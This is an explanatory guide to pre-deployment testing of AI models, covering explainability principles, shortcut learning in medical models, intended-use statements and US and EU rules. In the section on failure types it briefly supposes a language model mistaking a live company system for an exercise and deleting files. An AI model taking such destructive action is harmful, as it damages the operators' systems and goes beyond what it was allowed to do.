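# Testing whether an AI model can be explained, and is being used as intended, before deployment

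## What an explainability test checks and how a model ends up out of context

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Classifiers sort inputs into categories, such as ill and healthy, and language models produce text. Before an organisation deploys a model, its testers normally measure how often the model is right. They can also check whether anyone can accurately explain why the model gives its answers, and whether the organisation is about to use it for a purpose or in a setting that its developers didn't build it for.

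These checks belong together because a model can give correct answers for a bad reason, which may hold where the developers gathered their data but fail in the next town. Testers have some chance of foreseeing that failure if they know the model's reason, but very little if they know only its score.

### What counts as an explanation

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues define an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. They wrote for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement, when interest in the subject was growing, partly because some laws require reasons for automated decisions. A loan system's output is an approval or a refusal. Its process includes its design, its workflow and the data behind it, so a note on where the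 training data came from counts as an explanation even though it doesn't account for any particular decision. The definition is deliberately broad and includes false explanations, so whether an explanation is true must be measured separately.

Some models need no separate explanation, because a person can read them. A decision tree is a series of simple questions about the input, with each answer leading to another question or to a decision. Logistic regression gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable. Nobody can read a large neural network this way, because its behaviour depends on millions of numerical parameters at once, so people rely on a post hoc explanation, which is computed after training. Separate software usually produces it, often just by feeding the model chosen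 inputs and recording the outputs. Attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to one output, are widely used. The difference matters to testers because a post hoc explanation is separate from the model and may misdescribe it, which cannot happen when the model is its own explanation.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one decision or a few, and a global explanation accounts for the whole model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives both for a readable model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. In the local explanation for one patient, whose predicted chance of returning was 93%, the largest contributions came from 40 earlier inpatient visits, 19 of them in the past year. A graph of how predicted risk changes with age across all patients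 is part of a global explanation. A refused loan applicant mostly wants a local explanation, but a tester generally needs a global one as well, because sensible explanations for individual patients, however many, can miss a dangerous rule that applies only to patients nobody checked.

### NIST's four principles

Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for any system that has to be explainable:

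1. *Explanation.* The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process.
2. *Meaningful.* The people who receive the explanation can understand it.
3. *Explanation accuracy.* The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
4. *Knowledge limits.* The system operates only under the conditions for which its designers made it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

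Explanation accuracy, which much of the research literature calls faithfulness, is different from decision accuracy. A model can diagnose a patient correctly while its explanation points to the wrong part of the scan. It can also misdiagnose her while its explanation accurately describes how it made the mistake, which is more useful to a tester. Faithfulness is also in tension with meaningfulness. A complete account of a neural network's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful but useless to a doctor, while a one-line summary that the doctor understands at once will leave things out. Phillips and colleagues accept this tension and let the audience determine how much detail an explanation needs.

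The knowledge limits principle concerns whether a system should be deciding at all. The other principles concern the account a system gives of its decision and, as Phillips and colleagues point out, assume that it is working within the scope of its design. In their example, a user submits a picture of an apple to a system that classifies birds by species. A system that respects its limits replies that it can find no bird in the image and so cannot answer. They note that this message is both an answer and an explanation. If the picture shows a bird too blurred to identify, the system reports that instead.

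Suppose the classifier had named the apple a robin, and a post hoc method had traced this verdict to the apple's red, rounded shape. The explanation would be faithful and easy to understand, but the user still shouldn't rely on the verdict. An explanation is worth having only if the system is being used in its intended context, though often the explanation is what shows that the system is being used outside it.

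The apple is an easy case because anyone can see that it is not a bird. A photograph of a bird species missing from the training data is harder, because it looks like a proper input. The classifier may assign it to a familiar species with high confidence, and a confidence threshold then gives no protection. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of only limited work on evaluating knowledge limits, and their review of evaluation methods leaves that principle out.

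### Three failures

Phillips and colleagues cite 2011 guidance from the US Federal Reserve that traces the risk in relying on models to two main sources: errors in the model itself, and incorrect use of the model or use beyond its limits. AI models have a further source of risk, which should be named separately because it needs a different remedy.

*Misapplication* means using a model outside its intended use, which is the task, people, inputs, setting and decision its developers built and tested it for. The fault lies with the people who deploy the model. The model itself may be working exactly as designed, as when someone uses a bird classifier on pictures of fruit.

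A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't properly relevant to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of image classifiers that recognise cows well but fail when the cow is standing on a beach. Most cows in the training pictures stood on grass, and the classifiers had come to rely on the grass. Users may have applied these classifiers as intended, to detect cows, but the classifiers were partly detecting grass.

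A *misread context* occurs when a model treats its situation as something it is not. The risk is mainly with language models, because their behaviour depends on what the text they are given implies about their circumstances. For instance, a language model with access to a company's live computer system might treat the system as an exercise and delete files it would otherwise have left alone. This can happen even when operators are using the model for its intended task and it has learned no false cues about that task.

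One wrong output may come from any of these causes, or from several at once, and the output alone is not enough to identify which. Rewriting the user manual will not stop a model from relying on a shortcut.

### Why a held-out test misses a shortcut

The held-out test is the standard measure of accuracy. Developers set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and count how often it is right on the part it has not seen. The test catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but it misses one that relies on a shortcut, because the held-out data contain the same shortcut as the training data.

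In a toy example of this, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new pictures made in the same way, but it could have got the same score using any of the three rules. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had been using position.

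In a hypothetical example, hospital A scans half of its 1,000 patients on a portable machine, which staff wheel to the bedside of people too sick to move. Of the patients scanned this way, 90% have the disease in question, compared with 10% of the rest. Hospital B also has 1,000 patients, but it owns only portable machines, and 30% of its patients have the disease. A rule based only on the type of machine would classify every patient scanned on a portable machine as ill and everyone else as healthy.

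| Hospital and machine | Patients | Ill | Rule's verdict | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, portable | 500 | 450 | ill | 450 |
| A, fixed | 500 | 50 | healthy | 450 |
| B, portable | 1,000 | 300 | ill | 300 |

In hospital A the rule is right for 900 patients in 1,000, or 90%. In hospital B it labels everyone ill and is right for 30%, whereas labelling everyone healthy would be right for 70%. A held-out test in hospital A would not reveal this problem. If developers set aside 200 of its patients at random, about 100 will have had the portable scan, some 90 of them ill, and about 100 will not, some 10 of them ill. The rule will be right for roughly 180 of the 200, which is 90% again. Testing more patients from hospital A would only make that estimate more precise. Developers who choose by the held-out score would also reject a rival model that bases its predictions on the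 lungs and is right 85% of the time in both hospitals.

Something very similar happened with real X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. The researchers scored their models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the pooled Mount Sinai and Clinical Center images, ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, scored 0.861. A neural network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on pooled held-out images from those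 sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

There was a sign of this problem even without the Indiana images. The network scored 0.805 on held-out images from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the Clinical Center alone. The pooled score was higher than either, probably because much of it came from telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image helped identify the hospital, but cropping it out would not have solved the problem because most regions of an image were enough on their own.

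The Indiana figure calls for some caution because it rests on 39 cases of pneumonia and the three sources labeled their images differently. Zech and colleagues provided better evidence with a controlled experiment. They drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while varying each hospital's share of the cases. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the Clinical Center, which made the shortcut stronger, the held-out score rose to 0.899, but the Indiana score was no better, at 0.641.

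Testing the model at another hospital is a good remedy, but it can miss misleading cues that are also present there. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues point out that a model for detecting collapsed lungs may learn to look for the tube. Because tubes accompany collapsed lungs in most hospitals, the model could pass an outside test and then miss collapsed lungs in untreated emergency patients, who still need the diagnosis.

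### The asthma rule

The best-known case of a cue that carries over to new data was discovered because people could read one of the models. Caruana and colleagues describe a mid-1990s project in the United States that tested machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a less accurate method that produced plain rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

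*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the researchers took this rule to the doctors at their next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so serious a complication that pneumonia patients who had it usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care, and this care brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner. The model had recorded the effect of the treatment as a property of the disease. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

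No held-out test could have caught this, because the asthmatics in the held-out data had received the same care and survived at the same high rate. A model with the rule would score at least as well as one without it, and perhaps slightly better. The project's team assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too, and decided against using them on patients. The researchers knew several ways to correct for asthma, but they worried that the networks had learned other patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially vigorous treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

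Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's sets of data, covering 14,199 patients, with a kind of model meant to be both accurate and readable. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts that probability into a score, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features. The model only adds these terms up, so a doctor can look at the graph of each one and see what it contributes. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an unreadable method that combines many decision trees. People often assume that a readable model must be a less accurate one; on these data it was not.

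The asthma pattern turned up again, and this time chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care explained these too, but left the point for further investigation. People can set a misleading term to zero or redraw it by hand, but they can't tell from the graphs alone which terms are misleading, because the graphs show only correlations. It took people who knew how hospitals treat asthma to recognise that the asthma term was misleading.

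Whether the asthma rule is an error depends on what the model is for. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get. With that care, patients with asthma do have a lower risk of dying. The same model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment, because those decisions change the care that its predictions depend on. The numbers inside the model are identical in both cases, so a tester can't tell from inspecting them how the model will be used.

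## Writing down what the model is for

Testers can learn how an organisation will use a model only by asking, and they need a written record of the intended use to recognise whether the answer describes a misapplication. NIST's principle of knowledge limits also depends on this record, because a system can stay within the conditions its designers intended only if someone has written them down.

A written record of a model's purpose is more reliable than memory. Developers change jobs, buyers may know a product only from its brochure, and a team that wants to put a model to a new use has a motive to remember the original purpose as broader than it was. MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet*, an undated guide from a US non-profit that does research for government, lists unanticipated use among the reasons AI is hard to test. The people who use a system may not share its developers' goals or their understanding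 of it.

The statement also helps readers interpret the test results. An accuracy of 90% was measured on particular people and inputs, under particular conditions, and anyone who wants to rely on the figure elsewhere needs to know what those were.

### The six lines of the statement

A useful statement can fit on one page. It has to fix six things:

1. *The quantity predicted.* This is what the developers actually trained the model to predict, including the period it covers. For the pneumonia model, that is the risk of death with the usual hospital care, not simply the risk of death.
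2. *The people.* The statement names the groups in the data and the groups that the developers left out.
3. *The inputs.* For each input, it records how staff collect it and when it becomes available. A diagnosis that a clerk enters after a patient goes home can't inform the decision to admit her.
4. *The setting.* This covers the place, the period and the equipment, and how common the condition is there.
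5. *The user.* Someone will read the output, and it matters what training they have and what else they can see.
6. *The decision.* The statement sets out what the user does with the output, at what threshold, and what then happens to the people on either side of it.

A tester compares the statement with a proposed use by writing the same six lines for the proposal and checking the two versions line by line. Suppose a clinic bought a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, so that it could send reminders. The manager now wants to use it for double-booking, giving a second patient the same slot when the first seems unlikely to come.

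| Line | Statement of intended use | Proposed use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity predicted | Missed appointments among patients who got no reminder | Missed appointments now that the clinic sends reminders | Differs |
| People | Adults registered for at least a year | All adults | Differs |
| Inputs | Age, distance from the clinic, past attendance | The same, but new patients have no past attendance | Differs for new patients |
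| Setting | This clinic | This clinic | Matches |
| User | Software that sends text messages | Receptionists | Differs |
| Decision | Send a reminder | Book a second patient | Differs |

Suppose the model flags 200 appointments, and 80 of those patients would not turn up without a reminder. Using the model to send reminders produces 120 unnecessary text messages, which do little harm. Using it to double-book, with the same accuracy, leaves two patients competing for each of 120 slots. If the flagged patients also get reminders, and half of the 80 turn up as a result, the number of clashes rises to 160.

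A mismatch doesn't rule out the new use, but it shows which of the old evidence no longer applies. The manager then has to fill the gap, perhaps with attendance figures since the reminders began and a rule that receptionists never double-book a new patient. The decision line also depends on how many clashes the clinic is willing to accept, which is a judgement no test can make.

People tend to skip the lines for the user and the decision because those lines don't describe the model. MITRE describes a British case where they mattered most. In 2014, UK immigration rules required some foreigners to pass an English test, and the authorities used voice recognition to detect cheating, such as one person taking the test under several names. The government did not understand how often the software was wrong, and undertrained employees checked the recordings it flagged. The UK cancelled thousands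 of visas and deported people in error. Writing the error rate next to the decision to cancel a visa might not have prevented this, but officials would have had to accept that rate knowingly.

### Cost in place of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to decide who should be offered one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. By industry estimates, such algorithms score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

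The researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity its developers had trained it to predict, and the patients' later health records, which is access that outsiders seldom get. Their main sample, from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

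Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. To find out how far this affected selection, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

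The algorithm, which did not use race as an input, predicted a patient's total medical spending over the coming year, and this choice of target caused the gap. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely reasons, including trouble with transport or time off work, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because people who receive less care cost less, an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were.

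The first line of the comparison would have caught this, because the model predicted spending and the hospital wanted to know about need. The other lines would have shown little mismatch, since the hospital was scoring insured American patients from their insurance claims and using the scores to offer extra care, much as the manufacturer intended. However, the first line works only if its author copies it from the training data. The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, so a statement that repeated this goal would have matched the hospital's use, and the comparison would have missed the problem.

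A tester who notices the mismatch can measure whether patients with equal scores are equally ill. The mismatch alone would not have shown any harm. Sicker patients generally cost more, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost seemed a reasonable choice.

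The researchers then measured how much the choice of target mattered. They trained three models in the same way on the hospital's data, each to predict a different quantity, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3% of a held-out third of the data. The middle columns below show those patients' share of all costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and active chronic conditions.

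| Quantity predicted | All costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ only modestly in how well they find costly or sick patients, so a developer comparing accuracy could justify choosing any of them. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

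Review by doctors did little to make up for the wrong target, though human review is a common answer to worries about a model. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. The doctors may have made little difference because the score determined which patients they were prompted to consider.

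After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and found the same problem. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version with the same inputs and training process that instead predicted a mixture of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

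This kind of check may not need a large dataset. A later study of the same case, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, used a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, and labelled it with each of the three outcomes. The sample was 3% of the available data. The study reports that its measure, AEquity, could identify the least biased outcome from small samples. A hospital could try this before signing a contract if it has recorded some direct measure of health.

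The choice of inputs also depends on the first line. Living near a specialist clinic might help predict a patient's spending without indicating much about her health, so whether it is a good input could depend on which of the two is the target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the health-care case to examine how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a tool identifies.

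The programme is meant to help the patients who will benefit most, and even a perfect prediction of need would not have identified them. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume these are the neediest patients, but an extra appointment may not help some people who are very ill. Estimating benefit is a different and harder problem than predicting need, because it requires comparing what happens to similar patients with and without the programme. An honest statement of the model's purpose would record the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most, next to the decision it supports.

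### What US bank regulators ask for

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The new version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. It advises developers to begin with a clear statement of purpose. If a bank later extends a model beyond its original application, the agencies suggest that the bank analyse the new use and its limitations and review its existing controls.

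The agencies also say that a bank should normally validate a model before using it, partly by judging whether its design, assumptions and choice of data make sense, which they call conceptual soundness. Validators can assess the underlying theory of some models, but the agencies accept that interpretability measures, or a comparison with other models, may be more practical for others. They set no standard for how faithful interpretability measures must be, so a bank could rely on an explanation that misdescribes its model.

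The same principles cover models that a bank buys. A vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, but the Federal Reserve and its partners still expect the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to check that it still suits its purpose. MITRE describes a similar problem in government, where an agency's data and operating conditions may have changed since it briefed the vendor. A buyer can reasonably insist on a statement of intended use even when it can't get the code, because the statement reveals few trade secrets.

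The agencies state, though, that SR 26-2 is not enforceable and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because they consider both new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a language model that drafts the refusal letters. Banks must decide for themselves how to govern the excluded systems. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, announced plans to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including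 generative and agentic AI.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to have a written purpose. These include systems used for hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

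It defines the *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use, as the provider describes it in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. In a case like the one above, a company whose brochure promises to find patients with complex needs has arguably made that the intended purpose, even if it trained the system to predict cost. Providers must also consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour, so they can't escape responsibility for a predictable wrong use just by leaving it out of the manual.

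Providers must test a high-risk system before they put it on the market, using measures and thresholds set in advance and suited to its intended purpose. This suggests that accuracy at predicting cost would not be enough for a tool sold to identify need. The *instructions for use* must state the system's purpose, its measured accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also state how the system performs for particular groups and what kind of input data it needs. Deployers must follow these instructions.

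Of the six lines, the one stating what the system is designed to optimise is easy to miss, because the Act requires providers to record it in the technical documentation, which they keep for the authorities. A hospital might therefore read the instructions without learning that "risk" meant spending, unless the provider thought deployers needed to know this to interpret the output. The hospital should ask the provider what the system is designed to optimise.

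Under the Act, a company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system not previously classed as high-risk becomes its provider in law, with all the duties that follow. The original provider must then supply the information the company needs, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, adds that a breach of this duty to cooperate can lead to a fine.

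People have a *right to an explanation* of a decision that a deployer based on the output of a high-risk system in one of the listed areas of use, such as credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might satisfy this by describing its procedure and its main grounds for refusing credit. The Act does not expressly require a faithful account of what happened inside the model.

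Most of these duties do not apply yet. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the listed areas of use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

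The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the right to an explanation, and the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 has passed. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can enforce the right before December 2027.

The European Union has also given more weight to the provider's own wording. A component can count as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so a provider has some reason to describe such a component as a mere convenience. The amended definition limits this tactic because a component also counts if its failure would endanger people or property.

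### Context of use at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar idea, which it calls *context of use*. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, covers AI models that help produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of medicines. The draft asks a company to state the question it wants to answer and then the context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering it. The company then assesses the risk, plans and carries out tests suited to that risk, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that context.

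Risk in this scheme depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. One of the FDA's examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for monitoring after taking it. The company now proposes to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. If the model alone makes that choice, the decision relies on it heavily and a mistake could be fatal, so the company needs strong evidence. It would need less evidence if doctors also examined every participant before discharge. Here the fifth and sixth lines of the statement determine how much testing is enough.

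In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency jointly published principles for good AI practice in drug development, including a clear context of use. Neither document is binding, and neither covers AI that doctors use as a medical device, which the FDA regulates by its intended use and by the conditions and patients it is for.

### Model cards

Where no regulator requires a statement of what a model is for, developers usually put it in a model card, a short document published with the model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card lists the intended uses and users, the uses that are out of scope, the data, the test results for different groups, and the known limitations. One example in the paper, a card for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs, lists emotion detection as out of scope because the people who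 labelled the training pictures judged only whether a face appeared to be smiling. The gap between an apparent smile and an emotion is like the one between cost and need, and stating it on the card makes it visible to buyers.

In practice, many model cards are incomplete. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and often left out those on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact. Someone comparing a card with a proposed use therefore often learns how the developers trained the model but not where it fails.

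### When a model has no single purpose

Even a complete card can't establish what a general-purpose language model is for. The same model may draft emails for a law firm and summarise patients' notes for a hospital. Its developers trained it largely to predict the next piece of text and then to give answers that people or automated graders rated highly, and neither target is what the law firm or the hospital cares about. The customer chooses the people, the setting and the decision. Developers can list tasks the model is good at and uses they forbid, and the AI Act requires them to tell companies that build on their models which tasks they intended. But a long list of permitted tasks doesn't define an intended use in the sense needed here, because it leaves most of the six lines blank.

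The deployer therefore has to fill them in. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. Its statement might read:

- *Quantity:* a draft that includes every change of medication in the notes and nothing that the notes don't support.
- *People:* adult surgical patients.
- *Inputs:* typed notes in English, without scans.
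- *Setting:* this hospital's record system, with a named version of the model and a fixed set of instructions to it.
- *User:* the doctor who treated the patient.
- *Decision:* the doctor corrects the draft and signs it.

The model now produces text instead of a prediction, so the quantity line has to describe a good output precisely enough for two reviewers to agree on whether a draft meets the description. The setting line needs more detail than it would for a classifier, because a new model version or a reworded instruction can change the output even when nothing at the hospital has changed.

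The written statement helps the hospital recognise misuse that might otherwise look like a small convenience. If a manager suggests sending the drafts straight to patients, the user and the decision both change, and nobody is left to catch a missing drug. The statement also shows what the hospital has to test. A developer's published scores on general medical questions don't measure how often the model omits a change of medication from this hospital's notes, so the hospital must check drafts against its own records.

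## Tracing a decision to its inputs and finding cues that should not count

A statement of intended use lists the inputs a model is supposed to rely on, but finding out which inputs it actually uses requires a test. When people can't read a model's workings directly, testers usually start by scoring its inputs with an attribution method and looking for high scores on inputs that should not count, such as the type of machine that took an X-ray.

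After finding a suspicious score, testers still have to check whether changing the suspected cue changes the output, and whether the cue matters in many cases or only in the one they examined.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is among the most widely used attribution methods. It applies a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings fairly among its members. In SHAP the members are the model's inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between the output for one case and the output for a reference case. The score for input i is

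φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group. The terms mean the following:

- n is the number of inputs, and |S| is the number in the group S.
- v(S) is the model's output when it receives the real values of the inputs in S and reference values for the rest.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in the output when the software adds the real value of i.
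- The fraction is a weight. If the inputs join one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. The exclamation mark means a product of whole numbers, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1 by convention.

Suppose a toy model estimates the probability of pneumonia from two yes-or-no inputs: whether the lung shows an opacity (a pale patch that can be a sign of infection) and whether staff used a portable scanner. Its output is 0.1 with neither, 0.4 with only the opacity, 0.5 with only the portable scanner, and 0.9 with both. A patient has both, and the reference case has neither. The two inputs can be added in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half.

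| Order | Added by the opacity | Added by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity first | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Scanner first | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The scores sum to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Shapley's rule guarantees this for any model. It also splits joint effects equally. The opacity alone adds 0.3 and the scanner alone adds 0.4, but together they add 0.8, so each gets half of the extra 0.1.

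A radiologist who saw only the output of 0.9 would have little reason to question it, since the patient does have an opacity. The attributions should worry her, because more than half of the rise came from the scanner, which is not evidence about the lung. The use of a portable scanner indicates only that staff thought the patient was too ill to move, which they knew before they ran the model. She could then compare two other patients. The model gives 0.5 to one with clear lungs and a portable scan but only 0.4 to one with an opacity and a fixed scan, so it would rank the wrong patient as more likely to have pneumonia.

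The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs require four outputs, one for each combination, but 20 inputs require more than a million, and an X-ray has thousands of pixels. SHAP software therefore samples the combinations, or uses the structure of particular kinds of model, such as decision trees, to shorten the calculation.

### How the baseline and correlated inputs change the scores

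Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to fill in a value from the reference case, also called the baseline. The choice of baseline can decide whether a shortcut shows up. Suppose a hospital that owns only portable scanners tests the toy model, using one of its own patients with clear lungs as the baseline. The filled-in value for the scanner is then "portable". The output rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the opacity is credited with 0.4 and the scanner with 0.

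The model and patient have not changed, and the arithmetic is correct. The new scores explain why this patient differs from other patients with portable scans, and the scanner plays no part in that difference. But a tester who treats them as a general explanation of the model will miss the shortcut, even though it affects every patient at this hospital. It is safer to try several baselines, including cases from the places that supplied the training data, and to report which baselines produced the scores.

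Software can also fill in missing values from a set of background patients and average the outputs. The relationship between the inputs then matters. Suppose a cruder model reads only the scanner and outputs 0.9 for portable and 0.1 for fixed. Of 100 background patients, 40 have an opacity and a portable scan, 40 have neither, 10 have only the opacity and 10 have only the portable scan. The average output is 0.5. A patient with both features gets 0.9, which leaves a difference of 0.4 to divide between the features.

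One version of SHAP fills in the scanner type from all 100 patients, regardless of the opacity. Half of them had portable scans, so adding the opacity leaves the expected output at 0.5. The opacity gets a score of 0 and the scanner gets 0.4, which correctly describes the model. A second version fills in the scanner type only from patients who share the known inputs. Among patients with an opacity, 80% had portable scans, so adding the opacity raises the expected output to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The opacity then gets 0.12 and the scanner 0.28. To a radiologist, the model would appear to give some weight to the lungs, although it does not use the opacity.

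The first version is usually better for finding shortcuts, but it can combine values that never occur together, such as a newborn's age with an adult's weight. The model's output for such an impossible patient may mean very little.

Correlated inputs can also hide a shortcut by splitting its score between them. Suppose the hospital's records contain two entries, "portable scanner" and "scanned at the bedside", that always agree, and the first toy model relies on them equally. Each then gets 0.225 of the scanner's 0.45, and the opacity ranks first with 0.35. Testers can avoid this by adding the scores of closely related inputs before ranking them.

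### LIME and gradient methods

LIME, from 2016, explains a complex model's output for one case by fitting a simple model to its behavior on similar cases. The software makes many variants of the case, for instance by hiding patches of an image or deleting words from a text, and records the complex model's output for each. It then fits a straight-line formula to these outputs, giving more weight to variants closer to the original, and uses the formula's slopes as the scores. Like the general form of SHAP, LIME needs only black-box access, meaning the tester can see the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings.

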